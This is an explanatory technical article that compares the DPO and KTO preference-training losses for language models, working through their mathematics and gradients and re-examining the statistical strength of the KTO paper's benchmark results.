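# KTO against DPO: independent replications and head-to-head benchmarks

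## How DPO and KTO train a model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjust a language model so that it gives answers people like better. Both are applied after the model has learned to predict text, and usually after it has learned to follow instructions. DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. KTO trains on binary labels, which mark a single response as desirable or undesirable. A thumbs-up button on a chat service produces binary labels, whereas a preference pair requires someone to compare two answers to the same prompt.

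*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, and developers quickly adopted it. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on learning from human feedback, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. A year after DPO, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced KTO and reported that it matches or beats DPO even on data collected for DPO. Whether other groups can replicate this result depends partly on details of the two loss functions and of the tests.

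### The starting model and the implied reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training starts from two copies of the SFT model. The developers freeze one, called the reference model, and train the other.

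Both DPO and KTO measure change against that frozen copy. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the implied reward is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \Big[\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,\Big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. At the first step the two are identical and every implied reward is zero. If training doubles the probability of a response, its implied reward becomes 0.69; if training halves it, −0.69. Small changes add up over a long text: a 200-token response in which every token becomes 1% likelier has an implied reward of about 2. (Rafailov and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a constant β and call the product the reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues keep β outside, which makes the two losses easier to compare.)

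### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from the reference model. It equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is the average implied reward over responses that the model in training would produce.

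Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model is unnecessary. The model that best solves the RLHF problem has the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by $\exp(r^*/\beta)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, and then rescaled so that they sum to one. Rearranging this gives a response's true reward as β times its implied reward under that best model, plus β times the log of the rescaling term, $Z(x)$.

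Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, makes the probability that people prefer one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other one, and σ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the DPO loss is

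$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

The loss falls as the implied reward of the preferred response rises relative to that of the other response. Before training, both implied rewards are 0, and since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred response's implied reward to +2 and lowers the other's to −3, the gap is 5. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.47.

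The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Implied rewards of −1 and −6 give a loss of 0.47, the same as any other pair with a gap of 5, even though the preferred response is now less likely than it was at the start of training. Lambert says this happens in practice. The probabilities of both responses fall, and that of the rejected one falls further.

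### The KTO loss

With only one labelled response, KTO has no second response to subtract, so the loss needs some other standard of comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues took theirs from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In that theory people register an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, with diminishing sensitivity further out, and they typically feel losses more strongly than gains of equal size. The original value curve contains an exponent that made training numerically unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function, which has a similar S-shape. For a single response the KTO loss is

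$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises its average over the data. A desirable response costs less as its implied reward climbs above the reference point $z_0$. An undesirable response costs less as its implied reward sinks below $z_0$.

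The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of response matters. Both equal 1 by default, and trainers can raise one when the data contain many more labels of the other kind. β sets how quickly the curve flattens out on either side of $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it as a measure of risk aversion, but they note that in practice it works much like β in DPO and affects how far the model moves from the reference. The two are not interchangeable, because β multiplies a difference between two responses in DPO and one response's distance from a batch-wide average in KTO.

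In the DPO example, the desirable response had an implied reward of +2 and the undesirable one −3. With β again 0.1 and $z_0$ set to 1, their KTO losses are 0.475 and 0.401. If both rewards fall by three, to −1 and −6, while $z_0$ stays fixed, the losses become 0.550 and 0.332, whereas the DPO loss would not change. The total KTO loss hardly changes either, from 0.876 to 0.882, so the practical difference is slight for implied rewards this small. It grows as responses reach the flat parts of the curve.

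### Estimating the reference point

In theory $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model. Computing it properly would mean sampling fresh responses from the model at every step, which is slow. KTO uses a shortcut instead. Training software handles examples in small groups called microbatches, and KTO shifts the responses within each group by one place, so that every prompt meets the response that belongs to its neighbour. A question about arithmetic might end up next to somebody's poem. The software then computes the log-ratio for each mismatched combination and averages:

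$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

where $m$ is the size of the microbatch and the last prompt takes the first response. With four mismatched log-ratios of 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.3, and all four examples share it. If the average comes out negative the software sets it to zero, since a true KL divergence is never below zero.

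KTO's estimate uses mismatched prompts and responses because, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the responses in a feedback dataset were often chosen as notably good or bad, so their implied rewards under their own prompts are unusually large. The implied rewards of mismatched responses are closer to the model's general drift from the reference model. The estimate is still biased, as they acknowledge, and it requires one more pass through the model and at least two examples in a microbatch. They say trainers can instead fix the estimate at zero if SFT used the same responses that KTO then treats as desirable, because it soon approaches zero in that case.

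No gradient passes through $z_0$, which each training step treats as a constant, although its value changes from step to step. Within a step, $z_0$ can therefore change only how strongly a response affects the model, and a desirable response always pushes its own probability upwards. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer the intuition that a model cannot make progress by bluntly raising the probability of everything, because $z_0$ would rise too. That rise does cancel the gain in the loss, but it does not stop desirable responses from pushing their own probabilities up.

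### Splitting a pair

Most public feedback datasets contain preference pairs, so comparing DPO and KTO on equal data requires converting the pairs for KTO. For example, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a school problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell altogether? Suppose response A calculates 24 for May, adds 48 and answers 72, response B stops at 24, and an annotator prefers A.

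DPO treats this as one training example, the prompt with A preferred to B. Pair splitting turns it into two examples for KTO: the prompt with A, labelled desirable, and the prompt with B, labelled undesirable. $n$ pairs therefore become $2n$ labelled responses, and the KTO loss does not use the original pairing. The conversion is naive, as Ethayarajh and colleagues call it, because B would have been labelled undesirable even if it had also reached 72, but by a clumsier route.

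They also ran a stricter version, one-y-per-x, which keeps only one response per prompt. They put either A or B in the training set and discarded the other, so the set could not contain both responses to a prompt.

### Three related losses

Tables that compare DPO with KTO usually include several other methods. Three of these recur, and all three train on pairs. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, which pulls the gap between the two implied rewards towards the same fixed target for every pair (*Margin Adaptive DPO*, 2025). SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) adds to the ordinary SFT loss a penalty on the odds of the rejected response relative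 to the preferred one, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage.

### The tests

Four benchmarks carry most of the evidence. GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released, consists of about 8,500 school mathematics problems like Natalia's, of which 1,319 form the test set. Scoring is mechanical, because the final number is either right or wrong. The other three measure open-ended chat and rely on a stronger language model as judge. Meng and colleagues describe the versions that most later comparisons use:

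| Benchmark | Test items | Compared with | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | answer key | none | % correct |
| MT-Bench | 80 | nothing | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | rating from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo's responses | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4-0314's responses | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |

Judge models tend to favor long answers, so a method can win more comparisons just by making a model wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction that uses a regression to estimate how much of the judge's preference comes from the difference in length, then calculates a length-controlled win rate with that difference set to zero. The correction can reverse a ranking. In one of Meng and colleagues' experiments, on the Mistral-Instruct model, a method called CPO beat DPO on the raw win rate, 28.8%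 to 24.9%, but lost on the length-controlled one, 23.8% to 26.8%. The version of Arena-Hard they used has no such correction. They also found that MT-Bench barely separates methods, so a lead of 0.1 on it deserves little weight. They suspected the cause was its small size and its grading of each answer in isolation.

Chance matters on the larger tests too. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

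$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score near 50% on the full GSM8K test has a standard error of √(0.25/1319), or about 1.4 percentage points. On a subset of 200 problems, the standard error is 3.5 points. When two models each score near 50% on the full test, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.9 points if their errors are independent, and usually somewhat less, since both answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. So a two-point lead on GSM8K is weak evidence that one method is better. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs, since training the same model again with a different seed (the number that fixes the randomness of a run) gives a different model with a different score.

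### Same settings or separate tuning

DPO and KTO both need a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and a value for β. Published studies comparing the two methods use one of two approaches to choose these values.

In a same-settings comparison, all methods share one learning rate and one β, so only the loss function differs. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in their main experiments, using the default DPO learning rate and a β of 0.1 for both methods. But the same value need not have the same effect in two different losses, and they warn that the best DPO settings do not necessarily carry over to KTO, even for β. A shared setting can be close to optimal for one method and far from optimal for the other, in which case the result reflects the setting more than the loss.

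In a separately tuned comparison, researchers search for the best learning rate, β and other settings for each method, then report its best result. Meng and colleagues did this for all the methods they compared with SimPO. This is the more useful design for someone who has to pick a method and has the computing budget to tune it. However, a method that gets a wider search has more chances of a lucky score, and choosing settings by their results on the test benchmark inflates every method's scores. Researchers who propose a new method also have little incentive to tune its rivals thoroughly. That concern applies less to the comparison of DPO with KTO in the SimPO experiments, because both were rivals to the new method.

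## The KTO authors' own experiments

KTO came out of Contextual AI. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh announced that the method matches or exceeds DPO "without using preference data". But the three datasets behind that statement consist of preference pairs, which the researchers had split. The full paper, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

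The original results contain four claims that another group can test:

1. KTO matches or beats DPO when both train on the same preference pairs, split for KTO, in models from about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).
2. KTO's advantage grows with model size. This is the loosest of the four, a pattern in the results more than a measured trend.
3. Replacing DPO with KTO, and changing nothing else, greatly improves mathematics. The reported gain on GSM8K was 13.5 points.
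4. A sufficiently capable pretrained model can go straight to KTO without SFT and lose nothing by it.

### Seven model sizes

The largest experiment covered seven pretrained models: Pythia at 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters, and Llama at 7B, 13B and 30B. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on a mixture of three public datasets. Anthropic-HH records which of two chatbot replies people found more helpful or less harmful. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) takes its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and OpenAssistant consists of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Some models went through SFT on this mixture before preference training, while others went directly from pretraining to DPO or KTO. Ethayarajh also announced the release of 56 of the trained models, covering eight methods at each of the seven sizes, under the name Archangel.

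For each prompt, GPT-4 compared the model's response with the one people had preferred in the dataset. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 chose its response. GPT-4 never compared a DPO response directly with a KTO response. The instructions for Contextual AI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code library behind the study, give an example with 512 responses per model.

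Ethayarajh and colleagues describe SFT+KTO as competitive with SFT+DPO at every model size tested. This is consistent with parity, but a test of this kind can easily miss a modest difference. If two win rates are near 50% and each comes from 512 prompts, the gap between them has a standard error of about 3 points, so a true difference of 5 points would fail to reach significance more often than not.

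KTO and DPO differed significantly only in models that had skipped SFT. KTO alone beat DPO alone on all three Llama models. At 7B and 30B, the gap remained significant (p < 0.01) after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run several tests at once. None of the Pythia models showed a significant gap.

These results only weakly support the claim that KTO's advantage grows with model size. The gap was significant for Llama 7B but not for the larger Pythia 12B. Within the Llama family, it was significant at 7B and 30B but not at 13B. The two families were also pretrained differently, which could explain the contrast between them as well as size could. KTO's clearest wins in this experiment were against DPO without SFT, and few developers use DPO that way.

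### Training without SFT

The claim that KTO makes SFT unnecessary comes from the same runs. On Llama 13B and 30B, KTO was the only method in the study that was competitive on its own with the same method applied after SFT. DPO without SFT produced rambling responses that sometimes included entire invented conversations, and the average response became much longer. KTO without SFT kept the average length close to that of the SFT model, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest may explain why it performed well.

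The loss functions suggest a further reason. After pairs are split for KTO, half the examples are desirable responses, and training on each one raises its probability, much as SFT would. The DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. The lost probability then goes to other text, and nothing in the loss prevents that text from being rambling. Running SFT first at least starts the model where sensible answers are likely.

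In one of the printed examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues gave several versions of Llama 30B a conversation in which a user wants shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. The SFT+KTO model recommended *Narcos*, *Sons of Anarchy* and *Better Call Saul*. The SFT+DPO model answered, then wrote several more turns of the conversation for both user and assistant. SFT therefore did not completely stop DPO's rambling here, though a single example does not show how often this happens.

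The evidence that KTO can work without SFT comes only from two models in one family, evaluated on chat. It is unclear whether the result extends to other families, or to tasks, such as mathematics, where SFT might teach the model how to lay out its working.

### The human evaluation

Because GPT-4 had done most of the judging, Ethayarajh and colleagues also checked a result with people. They used versions of Mistral 7B trained on OpenAssistant with DPO and KTO, and randomly drew 256 multi-turn prompts from that dataset's test set. Workers at an outside annotation service chose between the model's reply and the dataset's. They skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each method. The margins below are 90% confidence intervals.

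| Judge | KTO win rate | DPO win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 10.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 5.2 points |

The human percentages correspond to 156 wins for KTO and 133 for DPO. That difference is significant at the 5% level, while GPT-4's smaller gap is not.

GPT-4 and the workers agreed on 68.7% of the KTO comparisons and 65.9% of the DPO ones. Two judges deciding independently, one choosing the model's reply 72.9% of the time and the other 65.2%, would agree on about 57% of comparisons by chance (0.729 × 0.652 + 0.271 × 0.348). So GPT-4 was a fairly noisy substitute for these workers. Random errors by a judge tend to shrink a real gap, so GPT-4 may have understated KTO's lead here and perhaps missed differences in the model-size study too.

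The human result is still better evidence for KTO than the Llama runs without SFT, because people judged it and DPO was performing respectably, but it covers only one base model and one dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to test Mistral 7B models trained on OpenAssistant, and KTO beat DPO at every temperature tested from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token; at 0 it never does. KTO's lead is therefore unlikely to be the result of a lucky choice of temperature.

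### Zephyr and the GSM8K result

The mathematics claim comes from a separate experiment on Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Its developers then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which an AI model had graded the responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from the same SFT model and trained it on UltraFeedback with several methods, each for one pass through the data.

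| Benchmark | Subject | SFT | DPO | KTO | KTO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice knowledge | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | +0.4 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | +13.5 |
| HumanEval | short programming problems | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | +0.8 |
| BBH | difficult reasoning tasks | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | +8.5 |
| TydiQA | reading questions in several languages | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | −5.3 |
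| AlpacaEval 2 | open-ended chat | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | +4.7 |
| Average | | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | +3.8 |

GSM8K accounts for about 60% of KTO's lead in the average. The differences on MMLU and HumanEval are negligible (one HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points). On TydiQA, the model scored about five points lower after KTO than before preference training. The main text of an early version of the paper included only MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and BBH, all of which favour KTO, while TydiQA and AlpacaEval 2 were in an appendix.

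The AlpacaEval gap is about three times its standard error on 805 prompts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. But these win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers could account for some of the gain.

DPO hardly improved the model. Its score rose one point on GSM8K, stayed the same on HumanEval, and fell two points on BBH. ORPO did no better, with an average of 35.7. The experiment cannot show whether DPO has little to offer on these benchmarks or whether the shared learning rate and β suited KTO better. In the second case, a separately tuned DPO would narrow the gap.

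### How large was the GSM8K sample?

Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, as are the scores of ORPO and the five KTO variants that Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested. If these scores came from the full set of 1,319 questions and were rounded to one decimal place, each would have only about a one in five chance of ending in .0 or .5, and the chance that all nine would is about one in two million. Scores from a sample of 200 questions would always be multiples of 0.5.

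*How Far Can Camels Go* (2023) gives the model eight worked examples before each GSM8K question, as the KTO evaluation does. To save time, it uses a random sample of 200 of the 1,319 questions, and it reports similar performance on the full set. Niklas Muennighoff, one of KTO's authors, also co-wrote *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), which reports results on the same kinds of benchmark under nearly identical settings, including a GSM8K score of 52.0. Contextual AI's instructions explain how to run the GPT-4 comparisons but not GSM8K, so KTO's use of a 200-question sample remains an inference, though a strong one.

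On 200 questions, KTO's 53.5% means 107 correct answers and DPO's 40.0% means 80. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.535 \times 0.465}{200} + \frac{0.400 \times 0.600}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points. The gap of 13.5 points is 2.7 times as large, so the choice of questions is unlikely to have produced all of it. A 95% interval nevertheless runs from about 4 points to 23. (This treats the two models' errors as independent.) A replication that found a gain of 5 points would not contradict the original measurement, although it would make the mathematics claim much less interesting.

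The BBH and TydiQA scores may also be based on samples of the questions. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes a similar protocol that uses 200 GSM8K questions, 40 from each BBH task and 100 for each TydiQA language. With 23 BBH tasks and nine TydiQA languages, that would give about 900 questions for each of those two benchmarks. If Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same, the BBH gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points and the TydiQA gap has one of at most 2.4. KTO's gain on BBH would then be well over three standard errors, making it the most secure of the three results. Its loss on TydiQA would be a little over two standard errors, nearly as well supported as the gain on GSM8K.

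The table also gives only one score for each method, with no spread across seeds. The sampling temperature may also have contributed to KTO's lead. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran all these evaluations at 0.7, so sampling sometimes picked unlikely tokens, and one bad token can ruin a multi-step calculation. If KTO had concentrated more probability on the most likely next token, fewer of its answers would be ruined this way, and some of its lead would disappear at temperature 0.

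### Which part of KTO made the difference

Comparing the KTO variants helps show where the gains come from, because all but one change only a single part of the loss. The variant without a reference model also raises the weight on desirable responses to 1.75.

| Training loss | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
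| KTO with −log σ in place of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with z₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

The version with −log σ scored almost exactly like DPO on all four benchmarks, including TydiQA, where that was an improvement over standard KTO. It still trained on single labelled responses and compared them with a reference point, but it lost the flat region of KTO's curve for examples that the model gets badly wrong. DPO's loss also uses −log σ, so it has no such flat region either.

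To see what the flat region does, take a desirable response of 200 tokens and suppose that training has made each token about 18% less likely. Its implied reward is then −40. With β at 0.1 and $z_0$ at 0, the input to σ is −4. The strength of the push on the response's log-probability is β times

$$\sigma(-4)\,[1-\sigma(-4)] \approx 0.018 \quad \text{for } 1-\sigma, \qquad 1-\sigma(-4) \approx 0.98 \quad \text{for } -\log\sigma$$

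At the start of training, the factor was 0.25 for KTO and 0.5 for the logarithmic version. For this response, KTO's factor has fallen to one-fourteenth of its starting value, while the logarithmic version's has nearly doubled.

KTO's gains on UltraFeedback therefore seem more likely to come from the shape of the curve than from the binary labels. Each variant was run only once, so the evidence is not conclusive, but the match with DPO across four benchmarks is unlikely to be luck. The running estimate of $z_0$ seems to matter less. Fixing it at zero lowered the score by 4 points on GSM8K, which is within the sampling error, and by 3.6 on BBH. When σ was replaced with a straight line, so that the loss pushes equally hard however far a response's probability has moved, the BBH score collapsed to 6.1.

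### Where the authors expect DPO to win

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that no loss, including KTO, is best in every setting. They recommend KTO when feedback consists of binary labels, especially when one kind of label is much rarer than the other. They are more cautious about recommending it for preference pairs, and expect DPO to work better if the data contain little noise and few contradictions.

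The flat parts of the curve explain this advice. KTO largely ignores desirable responses with a very low implied reward and undesirable ones with a very high reward. This helps when the response is mislabelled, but when the label is correct and the response is merely hard to learn from, the model fails to learn something necessary. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit as a result.

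They also have an argument about contradictory preferences. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer response $y_a$ to $y_b$, and the rest prefer $y_b$. The model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}$$

If 60% of annotators prefer $y_a$ and β is 0.1, the first factor on the right is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model made $y_b$ 100 times as likely as $y_a$, the trained model still makes $y_b$ about 1.7 times as likely as $y_a$, even though most annotators prefer $y_a$. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update with equal weights always raises the likelihood of $y_a$ relative to $y_b$.

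The proof compares DPO's final state with the direction of a KTO update, which somewhat favors KTO. In this example, DPO also raises the probability of $y_a$ relative to $y_b$, by a factor of 58, and then stops. KTO has no such stopping point. If $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the only possible responses and $z_0$ stays fixed, the KTO loss keeps falling until $y_a$ has all the probability, whether the majority is 51% or 90%. This is useful when the minority is mistaken, but DPO's partial shift may be better when annotators have different but reasonable tastes.

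Ethayarajh and colleagues use these arguments to explain their results. Public datasets such as SHP and OpenAssistant combine the judgments of many people who probably disagree, and AI grades like those in UltraFeedback can be inconsistent. The explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the amount of noise alone. A direct test would be to train models with both methods on the same set of pairs, before and after removing the unreliable ones, and check whether DPO catches up.

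## What splitting preference pairs discards

Splitting a preference pair keeps both responses, but the KTO loss does not use the fact that they answered the same prompt or that an annotator compared them.

Suppose two answers to one prompt deserve 9 and 8 out of 10, and two answers to another deserve 4 and 3. DPO learns to favour the 9 over the 8 and the 4 over the 3. After splitting, the 8 is labelled undesirable and the 4 desirable, so KTO makes a good answer less likely and a poor one more likely. Splitting therefore also adds a judgment about absolute quality that no annotator made.

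Whether a response is worth imitating also depends on the model being trained. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10. If the preferred responses in its training data are worth 8 and the rejected ones 6, imitating the preferred ones makes the model worse. They estimate that about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO can also harm a strong model this way, but its loss requires only that the preferred response become more likely relative to the rejected one, while KTO always pushes the preferred response's probability up.

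### How strongly each loss pushes

The gradients show what the missing comparison would have contributed. Because the reference model never changes, the gradient of a response's implied reward is just the gradient of its log-probability. The rest of the calculation is the derivative of each loss with respect to the implied reward. For DPO, the derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), which gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial r_w} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r_w-r_l)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial r_l} = +\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

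Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. A negative derivative means that training raises a response's probability. DPO pushes the two responses in opposite directions with equal strength, which depends only on the reward gap $r_w - r_l$.

For KTO, the derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)[1 − σ(u)]. With $z = r - z_0$ and both λ weights at 1,

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{KTO}}}{\partial r} = \mp\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,[1-\sigma(\beta z)]$$

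with the minus sign for a desirable response and the plus sign for an undesirable one. The other response to the prompt does not appear. The table gives the size of these weights for β = 0.1 and $z_0$ = 0.

| Situation | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO, on each response | KTO, on preferred | KTO, on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| Correctly ranked | 20 | −5 | 0.0076 | 0.0105 | 0.0235 |
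| Same gap, both 30 higher | 50 | 25 | 0.0076 | 0.0007 | 0.0070 |
| Same gap, both 30 lower | −10 | −35 | 0.0076 | 0.0197 | 0.0028 |
| Badly misranked | −40 | 40 | 0.1000 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

Changing the learning rate scales all of a method's weights by the same factor, so comparing rows within each method is more useful than comparing DPO's numbers with KTO's.

### Shifts that affect a whole prompt

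DPO gives the same weight in all three rows where the reward gap is 25, but KTO's weights vary widely. When both rewards are 30 higher, KTO almost stops promoting the preferred response and pushes the rejected one down ten times as strongly. When both are 30 lower, it mainly promotes the preferred response.

Shifts of this size are possible, because the implied reward of a 200-token response rises by 30 if each token becomes about 16% more likely. This could happen to both answers at once if, for example, both use a layout the model has recently learned to produce.

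The reference point $z_0$ corrects only part of the problem. If the implied rewards for every prompt in a microbatch rose by 30 and $z_0$ rose with them, KTO's weights would return to 0.0105 and 0.0235. But if the rewards for only one prompt in 32 rose by 30, $z_0$ would move by less than 1. $z_0$ also cannot follow implied rewards if they generally fall below zero, because KTO clamps the estimate to a minimum of zero.

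DPO's two weights always cancel, so its loss does not directly depend on the average implied reward for a prompt. KTO's weights usually do not cancel, so some of its training signal goes towards moving each prompt's average towards $z_0$. For a correctly ranked pair, KTO pushes the rejected response down more strongly than it pushes the preferred one up if the average is above $z_0$, and does the reverse if the average is below. This could keep good answers from becoming unlikely, but a preference for one response over the other does not imply that their average should move.

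Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities and the best RLHF model unchanged, but changes the values KTO assigns if the reference point stays fixed. They suggest this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. The result can equally support a criticism of splitting, which has to assume a constant for each prompt because preference pairs do not determine one.

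### Hard examples

In the last row of the table, the model has become much less likely to give the preferred response and much more likely to give the rejected one. DPO puts about 13 times as much weight on this pair as on the correctly ranked pair. KTO puts less weight on it than on the correctly ranked pair, by a factor of 6 for the preferred response and 13 for the rejected one.

Ignoring such pairs protects the model from wrong labels, but the model may underfit when the preferred response is, for example, a correct proof by an unfamiliar method. To reduce that risk, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. With β at 0.01, KTO's weight on each response in the misranked pair would be 96% of its value at the start of training, but β also affects how far the model moves from the reference model.

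This neglect of hard examples comes from the flat parts of KTO's curve, not from splitting. A loss can combine split data with DPO's logarithm, as one of the KTO variants on UltraFeedback did. Splitting does directly cause the sensitivity to shifts within a prompt, because it removes the comparison between the two responses. Any test of split data that also changes the curve mixes the two effects.

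### Rankings of three or more responses

Splitting discards more when annotators rank several responses to a prompt. Suppose they rank A above B and B above C, and the dataset records this as three pairs. After splitting, A has two desirable labels, C has two undesirable labels, and B has one of each.

With equal λ weights, KTO's two pushes on B have the same size and opposite directions. If both copies of B are in the same microbatch, the pushes cancel exactly, whatever B's implied reward. B then contributes nothing to the KTO update, even though annotators compared it twice. DPO pushes B down when comparing it with A and up when comparing it with C, and these pushes cancel only when the two gaps in implied reward are equal. If B's implied reward is already well above C's but not below A's, DPO mostly pushes B down.

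The KTO paper's theorem on contradictory preferences relies on the same cancellation. When a share $p$ of annotators form the majority, the conflicting labels leave a net push of $2p-1$ times the usual strength, or a fifth of it for a 60% majority. The preferences involving B did not conflict, however, because B can be worse than A and still better than C.

### Training on one response per prompt

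To test whether KTO was benefiting from data that had started as pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it on only one response per prompt (their one-y-per-x runs). On UltraFeedback, this halved the data but hardly changed KTO's average score.

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO, all responses | KTO, one-y-per-x |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
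| BBH | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

One-y-per-x scored lower than standard KTO on five of the six benchmarks, by an average of 1.6 points, but 6.5 points higher on TydiQA, so the two methods' overall averages were close. With one training run for each method and probably only 200 GSM8K questions, the differences on individual benchmarks are hard to interpret. Still, KTO kept most of its lead over DPO on GSM8K and BBH with half the responses removed.

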